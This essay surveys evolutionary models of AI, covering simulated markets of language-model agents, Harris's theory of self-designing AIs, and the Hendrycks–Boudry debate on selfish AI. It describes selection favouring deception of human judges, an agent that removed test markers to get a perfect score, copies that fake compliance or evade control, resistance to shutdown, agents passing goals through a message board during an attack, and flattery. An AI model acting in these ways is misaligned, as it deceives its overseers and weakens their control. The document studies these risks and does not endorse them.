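The opposition then changed from round to round, as each new warrior had to evolve against previous winners. Over successive rounds, the winners became better at fighting human-written warriors they had never faced, and one evolved warrior beat 80% of those human-written warriors. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, behaviour became slightly more alike, while the code remained just as varied. In general, the best warriors ran many processes at once, since an opponent had to stop all of them to win.

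### Language-model agents that can go bankrupt

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents in a market where they earned money by answering arithmetic questions. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

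One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. In a comparison group without selection, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents per round. They ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
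| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market didn't reward wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get the arithmetic right, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The agents could not have planned this, because they didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

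This experiment is more convincing than most because it had a comparison group. Accuracy seemed to rise even without selection, perhaps because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. That change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that selection may not explain the whole rise to 94%. Selection does explain the collapse to 10%, because accuracy showed no sign of falling without it.

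The changes took very few generations. In the market that charged for tokens, about two agents went bankrupt per round, so the population turned over roughly two and a half times during a run. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Even then, the average agent was still losing money, earning 100 units per answer and spending 160.

Two other studies let agents reproduce inside a simulated world. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to gather energy to stay alive and could use some of it to produce offspring. They reproduced without being told to, which the paper interprets as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". That interpretation goes too far, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about organisms that gather food and reproduce, and the agents might have been repeating a pattern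 from that text. The agents also began with identical prompts, so their different strategies are not evidence of selection among inherited traits.

*TerraLingua* (2026) gives agents limited lifespans and lets them leave behind texts that later agents can read and change. The agents developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government, and some texts formed branching lineages as agents built on earlier ones. Much of what accumulated was therefore in these shared texts.

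### From digital worlds to AI agents

Tierra's most important lesson for AI is that parasites need neither intelligence nor intent. Tierra's parasites spread by running a neighbour's copying routine, so the ban on overwriting other programs did not stop them. AI agents that share skills could have a similar weakness. If agents copied a skill because part of it was useful, a harmful instruction inside it could spread too, even if it could not copy itself.

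Tierra provides much less evidence about how likely this is. Its world had room for only 60,000 instructions, and Ray designed it to make copying easy. Programs had nothing to do except reproduce and got free memory on request, whereas an AI agent would have to pay for its server. Commercial agents also have customers who want something from them, which may change what selection favours.

Ray had to invent a new programming language because almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. For the same reason, he thought computer viruses were unlikely to evolve. Language models can change code with less risk of breaking it than random changes carry. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the agents they rewrote could still edit code.

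None of these experiments put a capable coding agent in a world where it could freely rewrite and copy itself. Such an experiment would show more directly what evolves, but it would also be riskier than Tierra. Ray ran his programs only on a simulated computer, so the real computer handled them as data and never ran them as its own code. He worried that self-copying programs evolving in real machine code could be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing.

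## What does theory predict when AI systems design their successors?

In Tierra and Avida, programs changed mostly through random errors, but agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine planned their changes and could give a successor a new tool. Mathematical models can show what these changes would lead to over many generations under stated assumptions, but some of the best-known results about evolution hold only when offspring closely resemble their parents.

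### The Price equation

A population's average can change because some parents leave more copies than others, or because offspring differ from their parents. George Price's equation separates these two causes. Let *z* be a trait expressed as a number, such as the length of an agent's prompt, and let *w* be fitness. A bar marks an average over the parents, and Δ marks a change from parents to offspring. Then

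Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

In the first part, the selection term, the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. In the second part, the transmission term, E is the average over parents of each parent's fitness multiplied by the difference between that parent and its offspring. A parent that reproduces little therefore contributes little to this term (Frank, 2011, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*).

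The earlier formula for the testers' share among the firm's ten agents is the selection term for a trait that equals 1 in testers and 0 in plain agents. The transmission term was zero because each copy had the same prompt as its original. When the firm wiped the prompts and gave the extra line to one new agent in five, selection still added 0.23 to the testers' share in the first week, but transmission reduced it by the same amount.

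Fitness is a number, so the equation also applies to average fitness. Suppose two variants are equally common, and the first leaves one copy and the second leaves three.

| | Less fit variant's line | Fitter variant's line | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 50%, fitness 1 | 50%, fitness 3 | 2 |
| Offspring, if copies are exact | 25%, fitness 1 | 75%, fitness 3 | 2.5 |
| Offspring, if the fitter variant's successors are worse | 25%, fitness 1 | 75%, average fitness 2 | 1.75 |

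The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is 1 here. Dividing by the mean of 2 gives a selection term of 0.5, so selection alone raises mean fitness from 2 to 2.5. In the last row, three-quarters of the offspring are on average one unit less fit than their parents, so the transmission term is −0.75. Mean fitness therefore falls from 2 to 1.75, even though selection favoured the better variant as strongly as before.

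The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published the best-known result about mean fitness in 1930. If copies are exact, the transmission term disappears and the change in mean fitness equals the variance divided by the mean. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness rises for as long as the variants differ. In the example it goes from 2 to 2.5, then to 2.8, and approaches 3, the limit because selection among exact copies can't produce anything better than the best variant already present. Further progress requires copies that differ from their originals, and Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise in that case.

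*Price's equation made clear* describes the Price equation as a mathematical identity, a rearrangement of definitions that holds for any population but predicts nothing by itself. Making a prediction also requires specifying how offspring will differ from their parents. In organisms, most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so transmission usually works against selection. An AI system that designs its own successor may or may not improve on itself most of the time.

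### A tree of programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London models the evolution of AI systems that design their successors. Standard models treat mutations as small, random and roughly reversible, so a population tends to settle into a stable mix of types. But a self-designing AI might produce a successor that has little in common with it, and its lineage might never return to an earlier design.

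Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree. The evolving population starts from one program at the root, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. Branches never rejoin, so each position in the tree comes up only once, although a program's successor can be a copy of it. The space of programs is large enough to treat as infinite. One terabyte of memory could hold any of about 7 × 10<sup>2,408,239,965,311</sup> programs, nearly all of which would crash or get stuck in a loop.

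Two quantities determine what happens on the tree. The design probability *Q*<sub>*nm*</sub> is the chance that program *m*, if it produces a successor, produces program *n*. It depends only on the code of program *m* and the computer that runs it, so people can't set it. Fitness is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's successors. They might base it on how well the program does a job, or on their impression after talking to it. The model is therefore a breeder scenario in which people control reproduction but not design.

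If *y*<sub>*m*</sub> is the amount of program *m* in one generation and *w*<sub>*m*</sub> is its fitness, then the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

*y*<sub>*n*</sub> = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *Q*<sub>*nm*</sub> *w*<sub>*m*</sub> *y*<sub>*m*</sub>

where Σ<sub>*m*</sub> means adding up over all possible parents. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and designs program B with probability 0.7 and program C with probability 0.3. One unit of A then gives rise to 1.4 units of B and 0.6 units of C. If B has a fitness of 1 and C a fitness of 4, B's successors will amount to 1.4 units and C's to 2.4. C's line started as the smaller of the two but now makes up 63% of the population.

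### Long-run growth

A program's own fitness determines only how much its immediate successors receive. To compare long-run prospects, Harris defines the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

*g* = lim<sub>*s*→∞</sub> *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>

This is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation over a very long time. In the table below, one lineage starts with a fitness of 3 and then stays at 1 forever, and the other has a constant fitness of 2.

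| Generations | Size: 3, then 1 for ever | Average growth factor | Size: constant 2 | Average growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.25 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.12 | 1,024 | 2 |

The first lineage's exponent is 1 and the second's is 2. The first is ahead after one generation, but after ten it makes up only 0.3% of the two lineages combined. Judging the founding programs by their own fitness would therefore favor the lineage that ends up smaller.

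Harris proves that the exponent is a geometric mean, taken across generations, of the lineage's ordinary average fitness in each generation. A lineage therefore grows more slowly when its fitness varies between generations than when it varies by the same amount within each generation. If half of a lineage has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 4 in every generation, the lineage grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation, or 6.25 over two generations. If the whole lineage alternates between 1 and 4, it grows by a factor of only 4 over two generations.

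A similar effect can stop biological evolution from producing the fittest type. Suppose a very fit type leaves three offspring but only half are viable, while a sturdier type leaves two and 90% are viable. The first grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation and the second by 1.8, so the sturdier type wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because a type on a low, broad peak of fitness can outcompete one on a tall, narrow peak. Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed it. A highly capable AI that usually designs faulty successors would have the same problem.

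Exponents can stay the same or fall along a branch but never rise, because a descendant's lineage is part of its ancestor's. If the exponents exist, the lineage of any program with a lower exponent than the root's will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

Harris illustrates this with a tree in which each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The root has a fitness of 1. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, and each later step is half the size of the one before. A line that always steps up approaches a fitness of 2. A line that first steps down to 0.5 can only approach 1, even if every later step is up. Only programs with no downward step in their ancestry have descendants that last.

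In other trees, a step that lowers fitness may be the only route to a better design. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent and one of the Avida lineages that evolved EQU both had such steps in their ancestry. A program that takes such a step can have low fitness and a high lineage exponent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by adding up the results of each agent's descendants, which is an attempt to estimate something similar. But it can use only the descendants that already exist, whereas a lineage exponent depends on the lineage's whole future.

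### Why fitness need not rise

In the simplest case where selection fails, each program designs exactly one successor, so the tree of descent has a single branch. If each successor is a little less fit than its parent, mean fitness falls every generation and can approach zero. People control the fitness function, but they can't use it to choose a better program because there is only one kind of program at a time. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is negative.

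Harris acknowledges that this seems odd, since it is unclear why a self-designing AI would make successors less intelligent than itself. One possible answer is that designing agents and doing tasks are different skills. The weakest Gemini model in the *Pokémon* experiments did worse when it edited its own scaffold, presumably without trying to.

A real company would notice the decline and go back to an earlier version. The single-branch tree rules this out because no program in it produces a copy of itself. Harris therefore adds two conditions that represent different ways of keeping what already works.

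### Preservation and locking

Under preservation, every program has at least a fixed probability *η* of producing a successor that is no less fit than itself. For example, each program might sometimes propose itself as its successor. Harris proves that mean fitness, averaged geometrically over many generations, then can't stay below *η* times the best reachable fitness. This is because, even if we ignore every successor that is less fit than its parent, the rest still make up at least a share *η* of each generation's output, and their fitness never falls.

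This guarantee is weak. If *η* is 0.1 and the best reachable fitness is 5, the long-run floor on mean fitness is only 0.5, and a population can stay at that floor. This happens if a program with a fitness of 5, and every copy of it, produces a copy of itself 10% of the time and a dud, which leaves no successors, 90% of the time. Each later generation is then 90% duds, with a mean fitness of 0.5. In other trees that meet the condition, mean fitness keeps rising and falling for ever.

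Locking is a stricter condition that requires every program to have a probability of at least *η* of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. In the example, the first generation again contains 10% copies and 90% duds. But the copies are now locked, so the second generation has no new duds and its mean fitness is 5.

If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, locking makes mean fitness converge to that limit, and almost the whole population ends up with a fitness close to it. This holds even if designs only get closer to the limit and no program ever reaches it.

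The proof divides the population into two groups, using a fitness threshold slightly below the best reachable value. If *η* is 0.1 and the best reachable fitness is 5, the threshold could be 4.8. One group is then all locked copies with a fitness above 4.8, and the other is everything else.

1. The high group grows by a factor of more than 4.8 per generation in the long run. Since fitnesses arbitrarily close to 5 are reachable, some program will eventually have a fitness of, say, 4.9, and its locked copies will multiply by 4.9 every generation.
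2. The rest grows by a factor of at most 4.8. Programs with a fitness of 4.8 or less can't exceed that rate. An unlocked program with a higher fitness leaves at most 5 successors per unit, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the high group. At most 4.5 remain.
3. Locked copies never produce anything else, so the high group loses nothing to the rest. Its share of the population therefore approaches 100%, and mean fitness can't stay below 4.8.

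The same argument works for 4.9, 4.99 or any other threshold below 5. Mean fitness can't exceed 5, so it must converge to 5.

The theorem describes where the population ends up but not how long it takes to get there. If the high group grew by a factor of 4.9 each generation and the rest by 4.8, the rest would need about 112 generations to shrink by nine-tenths relative to the high group. Finding the program with a fitness of 4.9 could take far longer.

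Locking also has a drawback, because the share of the population that still redesigns itself falls to zero. If people stop running the few programs that remain unlocked, they end the search for new designs.

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking no longer guarantees a population of good programs. Each new program might be so much fitter than its predecessors that its successors outnumber all the locked copies. If nearly 90% of those successors are duds, so is nearly 90% of the population, and this can happen in every generation. Mean fitness still reaches higher and higher values because a minority of programs is extremely fit.

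Harris concludes that keeping fitness bounded may help. People could do this by capping the computing resources that any program's successors receive. But once several programs reach the cap, selection no longer favors one over another, so the cap would have to be high enough to leave room for real improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive works somewhat like preservation, because an agent never leaves it and can become a parent again. A company's stored model weights work the same way. But storage is not quite locking, because a stored version doesn't multiply in proportion to how good it is. Harris also assumes that each program has a fixed fitness, whereas the value of a real system depends on its rivals. A coding agent that was widely used in 2025 would be used much less in 2026, when it faced newer rivals, even if every copy were exact.

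### Good averages and catastrophes

High fitness means only that a program's successors get a lot of computing resources. To connect fitness with human interests, Harris gives each program a utility, its value to people, which may depend on fitness but need not be fully determined by it. With locking and bounded fitness, the population's expected utility also converges if the average utility of programs at each fitness level is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. The limit is the average utility of programs with the best reachable fitness. That average could be high or low, depending on what people reward.

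One catastrophic variant can make the average value of a population of programs negative, even if all the others are useful. Suppose that, out of a million programs, 999,999 are each worth 1 to people and one does damage worth 10 million. The average is then about −9. If there is no limit to how much harm one program can do, expected utility can fall without limit even as the share of harmful programs approaches zero.

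Selection is a poor defence against such a program. People can refuse to give it any successors, but it may already have run by the time they find out what it does. The number of dangerous programs can also grow while their share of the population shrinks. If the population grows tenfold every generation and the dangerous share halves, the number of dangerous programs still grows fivefold.

### Usefulness and deception

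Harris's argument about deception starts from the assumption that people judge which programs deserve resources, and that a program can impress them in two ways. It can be useful, or it can make itself look more useful than it is. Fitness is then the sum of a contribution *u* from usefulness and a contribution *d* from deception:

*w* = *u* + *d*

Each contribution has an upper limit, *u*<sub>max</sub> and *d*<sub>max</sub>. Harris also assumes that the two limits can be reached together, so that some reachable programs come as close as we like to being both maximally useful and maximally deceptive. The best reachable fitness is then *u*<sub>max</sub> + *d*<sub>max</sub>, and under locking the population's mean fitness converges to it. Since average usefulness can't exceed *u*<sub>max</sub>, average deception must satisfy

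*d̄* ≥ *w̄* − *u*<sub>max</sub>

As *w̄* approaches *u*<sub>max</sub> + *d*<sub>max</sub>, the right-hand side approaches *d*<sub>max</sub>. If usefulness can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 4, a population with a mean fitness of 9.9 must have an average deception of at least 3.9 and, by the same reasoning, an average usefulness of at least 5.9. Selection therefore produces programs that are both very useful and very good at fooling their judges.

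The derivation applies to deception and to any other trait that adds to fitness independently of usefulness, such as a pleasant tone or a famous brand. It requires only that people reward an impression that some programs can create without doing the work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both limits can be reached together, which doesn't follow from the existence of the two limits. Suppose the most useful program gets 6 units of fitness from usefulness and 1 from deception, for a total of 7, while the most deceptive gets 4 from each, for a total of 8. If these are the only choices, selection favours the second program, and people lose usefulness as well as honesty. If the most deceptive program got only 2 from usefulness, its total would be 6 and selection would favour the more honest program. How much deception evolves therefore depends on how much it reduces usefulness,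 which the model doesn't specify.

Harris also assumes that the judges never change. Real judges might learn to recognise a trick and stop rewarding it, which would lower the fitness of every program that relied on it. But programs that used tricks the judges had not yet discovered would keep their advantage.

### Automated scoring

One remedy Harris suggests is to stop using human judgment to allocate resources. If a program's successors get resources according to its automatically checked performance on a computational task, fooling people adds nothing to fitness. The term *d* then disappears, and selection no longer favors deception.

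Reward hacking remains possible, as Harris acknowledges. A program can raise an automatic score, too, either by doing the task or by exploiting flaws in the test. If *d* stands for what a program gains from such flaws, the same derivation applies. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers got a perfect score this way, with no human judge to deceive.

Automated scoring may still be the safer choice, because a trick that exploits a flaw in one benchmark may be useless elsewhere, while skill at misleading people would be useful almost anywhere. But it is hard to keep human judgment out entirely. Researchers discovered the missing markers by looking at what the agents had done. If they delete every agent whose behaviour looks suspicious, an agent can again leave more copies by looking innocent. Repairing the test instead would change the score for all agents, including those that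 had looked innocent. Using another language model as the judge would not avoid the problem, because agents might evolve to mislead that model.

Better search does not make up for a bad test. Lo and Zhao show this with a model in which each generation faces one of two conditions, and an individual leaves offspring only if it chose the action that suits the condition. A lineage whose members always choose the action suited to the more common condition dies out the first time the other one occurs. A lineage does best by dividing its members between the two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds.

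Suppose the first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. At first, only one individual in 10,000 already has the right 60–40 split. Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations it took for the growth lost to outdated behaviour to fall to 1% of its initial level:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 22 |
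| Inherited learning, plus one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Inherited learning, plus the best of ten trial variants | 3.9 |

They then gave the agents a test that rewarded the wrong split. The agents approached it as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and trying more variants got them there sooner. If the test rewarded an 80–20 split, for example, agents that started at 40–60 would move past the best split toward 80–20. According to Lo and Zhao's formula, they would then grow about 10% more slowly per generation than agents with the right split. Agents that had never adapted would grow only about 8% more slowly, so adapting would raise the population's test scores but slow its actual growth.

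In this model, if some lineage has the right split, selection eventually corrects the mistake because that lineage outgrows the others. The correction can be extremely slow if the test is only slightly wrong. The "right" behaviour is whatever leaves the most offspring, so the correction would help people only if that behaviour happened to serve their interests.

### Communication, merging and human responses

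Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs can't communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people. People respond to the programs only by applying a fixed rule for allocating resources. The tree also gives each program a single parent, which rules out model merging and the reuse of code from other lineages.

With merging, agents could copy a skill from an unrelated lineage, so the skill could outlive the lineage that invented it. We could then learn little from a lineage exponent about which traits last. Even without merging, Harris's formula for growth applies to whole lineages but not to traits in general, because programs that lack a trait can produce successors that have it.

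*Interactive Alignment* (2026) adds interaction and partial copying, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do. In its model, agents make decisions that affect other agents and people, their stored instructions change, and successful agents spread all or part of those instructions. The paper describes the model as a stylised picture of a speculative and distant future, but also argues that something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents in an evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents apparently did not copy themselves in full, but they passed information and goals to later agents through an improvised message board.

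Interactions between lineages can also undermine safety tests on single lineages. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that two lineages can grow together even if each would shrink alone. It also proves that selection can raise a population's average risk even if no variant becomes more dangerous.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds human responses. In its model, a running copy of an AI can spend some of its resources serving people or use all of them to replicate. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, hits every copy in a lineage at once. People can then restore some copies, and they try to choose those that helped them.

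Helping slows replication in normal times but works as insurance against shocks. A lineage therefore often grows fastest in the long run, by the same kind of geometric average that Harris uses, if some of its copies help and others don't. When people offer no reward except restoration, and choose better than at random, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

*q*/*c* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1)

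or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. Here *q* is the chance of a shock per generation, *c* is the share of resources that helping costs, and *s* is how accurately people pick out the helpful copies. The lineage's ability to restore its own copies, relative to people's ability to do so, is *h*. With a 10% chance of a shock and a cost of half the resources, the formula gives these results:

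| People's accuracy | Lineage's own ability to recover, relative to people's | Share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 90% | None | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |

Even a small ability to recover without people can eliminate helpful behaviour, at least with these made-up numbers. If people choose at random, selection favours giving no help, even if every lineage depends on people, because a thriving human population benefits the lineages that contribute nothing as much as those that help. If people also give rewards in normal times, and helpful copies receive them often enough to offset the disadvantage of helping, selection favours helping in every copy.

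People could instead restrict copies that they judge to be unhelpful. If the restrictions are weak, selection would still favour copies that ignore people. But if people sometimes misjudge copies, very strong restrictions can favour copies that fake compliance or evade control over those that help. Restrictions of intermediate strength can favour real help, but selection can undo this after the restrictions end unless people continue to reward helpful copies.

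## Does selection make AI selfish or deceptive?

In Harris's model, selection produces deceptive programs if people reward programs for making a good impression and deceiving people does the programs little harm. The model can't show whether real developers and customers reward AI in this way. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would lead them to, and that the most influential AI systems would end up selfish. Boudry and Friederich disagreed, and in 2026 Boudry continued the argument with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

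### Selfish traits and selfish motives

*Evolutionary Pressures*, a page from Hendrycks's AI Safety Book, defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. A trait can be selfish in this sense without any motive behind it. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into cattle. It infects an ant and makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow may eat them both. This behavior evolved because flukes that made ants climb left more offspring than flukes that didn't.

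An AI agent can have a selfish trait without a selfish motive. *The Selfish Machine* calls an agent selfish in motive to the extent that its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. An instruction to keep spare copies on unknown servers would be a selfish trait even if the agents carrying it had no such goal.

Hendrycks measures selfishness by copies of information, not by the welfare of individuals. By this measure, an agent could be selfish without preserving itself, for example if it shut itself down to free memory for ten copies of itself. An agent that helped other agents with the same weights but never helped people would also be selfish.

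He also uses the word "selfish" very broadly. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, also counts AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI, because this reduces human control. But people would adopt both kinds of AI because they were useful, so the examples are better evidence that useful products can do harm than that AI will spread by harming people.

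### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Companies and armed forces compete to build and use AI. Many different systems will therefore exist, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold.
2. Under those conditions, selection tends to favour traits that spread copies of their bearers, even at the expense of others.
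3. The conditions that make altruism pay among animals and people will mostly be missing between advanced AI and people.
4. Developers can't simply select against selfish traits, because those who do may lose to competitors who don't.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish towards people.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first step, that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. This doesn't establish much, since Hendrycks's own list of things that meet the conditions includes languages, musical genres and car designs. Hendrycks replies that the conditions guarantee some selection and that only its strength is uncertain. He argues that selection will be strong if AI changes quickly, comes in many varieties and faces a lot of competition.

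His main example for the second step compares a company that tells its agents never to break the law with one that tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have all the options the first company's agents have, plus some illegal ones. If the profits from breaking the law exceed the fines, the second company grows faster and others copy its agents. Being hard to switch off could spread in the same way. A company that needs to save money will probably switch off an agent that runs on its own rather than one that is tied into payroll, billing and deliveries.

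### Why altruism might not extend to people

Animals often help each other, so the third step needs a separate argument. Biologists explain much of this help by kinship. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, selection favours helping a relative if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely they are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more pays, because ½ × 3 is more than 1. Hendrycks points out that AI has no close kinship with people. With *r* at zero, no benefit to people is large enough. Copies of one model have an *r* close to 1, so kin selection would lead them to help each other instead.

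An AI can also gain from helping someone who returns the favour. Suppose helping a person uses one unit of an AI's resources, and half the time the person returns a favour worth three. The AI gets back 1.5 units on average, so it gains by helping. If it becomes so capable that the favour is worth only one unit to it, it gets back 0.5 on average and loses by helping. Hendrycks similarly expects reputation to stop giving AIs a reason to help people, because a very capable AI would need a good reputation among other AIs more than among people.

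Competition between groups can favour cooperation within each group, but this would protect people only if mixed groups of AIs and people did better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks also says that relying on AI to become more moral as it becomes more intelligent means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AI would act on them.

The argument from returned favours is sound, but it applies only when AI needs little from people. Today's systems run on hardware that people build, power and pay for, so they leave more copies mainly by being useful to people. None of these mechanisms covers selective breeding, either. Sheepdogs work for shepherds because shepherds chose which dogs had puppies, not because the dogs were the shepherds' relatives or had ancestors that calculated the value of future favours.

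### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich's central reply to Hendrycks is that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's broad sense covers dog breeding and AI development as well as evolution in the wild. But the expectation of selfishness comes from the second sense, blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and when a dog attacks humans, they often kill it or stop it from breeding. This process involves variation, heredity and selection, but it produces something close to the opposite of selfishness.

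In this reply, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because what evolves depends on what the breeders want. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection and argues that breeders under competitive pressure have little choice, because they select whatever keeps them in business. If someone breeds an AI to be more competitive, he says, we can just as well call that natural selection. By this standard, nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection.

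Competition limits what a company can select for, but a company that needs customers still faces different pressures than a parasite that needs hosts does. The company selects AI systems for how profitable they are, not for how docile they are or how well they copy themselves. Whether selection favors selfish or deceptive AI therefore depends on whether those traits are profitable.

Hendrycks uses the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, an unrelated system from the 2010s, used a neural network and learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step, developers gave up some transparency for better performance. This is fair evidence that developers will trade safety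 properties for ability, but it doesn't show that any of these systems became selfish.

Boudry and Friederich answer with examples of industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions, and now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. In these industries, customers' preferences, regulation and liability made safety profitable. They acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure, but they see no reason why either fact should make it selfish.

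However, passengers have a reason to avoid an unsafe airline because they are on the plane, whereas a company that uses a ruthless sales agent may profit while other people are harmed. Another of Hendrycks's examples, Volkswagen, fits this case better. The company installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. This deception happened because Volkswagen had full control over the design. Domestication offers the public little protection if the breeder wants to deceive them.

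The two sides agree about feral AI. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would develop drives for dominance and self-preservation, and would resist being switched off, if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They also can't rule out that someone will start such a contest, deliberately or by accident. They deny only that competition between companies is already such a contest.

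### Intelligence and control

The PNAS paper of April 2026 objected to the comparison with domestic animals. Boudry answered in an essay and then in a short commentary in PNAS. In July Müller and colleagues replied to the commentary, and Boudry responded in a second essay. Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong. They don't claim, as Hendrycks does, that market competition already amounts to uncontrolled evolution.

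Their main objection is still that developers, unlike farmers, select for intelligence, the trait that control depends on. Boudry replies by pointing to chess computers and by arguing that a desire for dominance or self-preservation has to come from either programmers or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. It is easy to accept that they will be more able, since a more intelligent system can find more ways to deceive. But the claim that they will be more likely to do so needs a further reason, because a system that can deceive people won't necessarily do it.

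But people can lose control of a system that has no desire to escape. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. Suppose nine of the firm's ten coding agents ask permission before running a risky command and finish 20 jobs a week, while the tenth never asks and finishes 30. If the firm copies its agents in proportion to the jobs they finish, those that never ask make up 46% of the population after five weeks and 86% after ten, even though no agent wanted more freedom. The firm could prevent this by counting asking permission as part of the job, but fewer jobs would get finished, which its competitors might not accept.

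### Many breeders

One objection is that open-weight models have many selectors and no central control. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. Dog breeders, for example, took dogs in many directions.

When users share a preference, selection can make AI systems more alike, for better or worse. Dogs range from chihuahuas to Great Danes because people wanted different sizes, but most owners wanted a dog that wouldn't bite them. Similarly, if most users want an assistant that follows instructions, that trait will spread through otherwise different models. So will a tendency to agree with users, if most of them enjoy it.

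The next objection is that selection after release could bring back selfish traits that the company had removed. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, an attacker for offensive ability, and a spammer for getting past filters. Boudry accepts that this can do harm but says that people are still choosing the traits, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so blaming "selfish" AI would be misleading. Müller and colleagues had asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect. Boudry compares this to saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people by making the dog fluffy.

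He is right that people's intentions explain a lot here. This matters for remedies, because governments can regulate a company's deliberate choices, such as a tobacco company's, but not accidents. But breeders often choose a result without choosing the trait that produces it. A spammer who keeps whichever variants get through wants only to reach more inboxes. The filters' weaknesses determine which traits achieve that, and the spammer may never learn what those traits are. If one of them is behaving normally whenever a message looks like a test, the spammer has bred for deception without having thought of it.

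### Flattery as a test case

Flattery is the clearest evidence so far about what users select. In 2023 Hendrycks predicted that human ratings would encourage it, because raters can reward only what they believe to be right and may prefer to hear that they are right. He classed this as a case of seeming useful without being useful. Boudry also says that current AI systems are sycophantic, but he presents this as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated them. Both descriptions can be true, because an AI bred to please people may do so at the expense of their interests.

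In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

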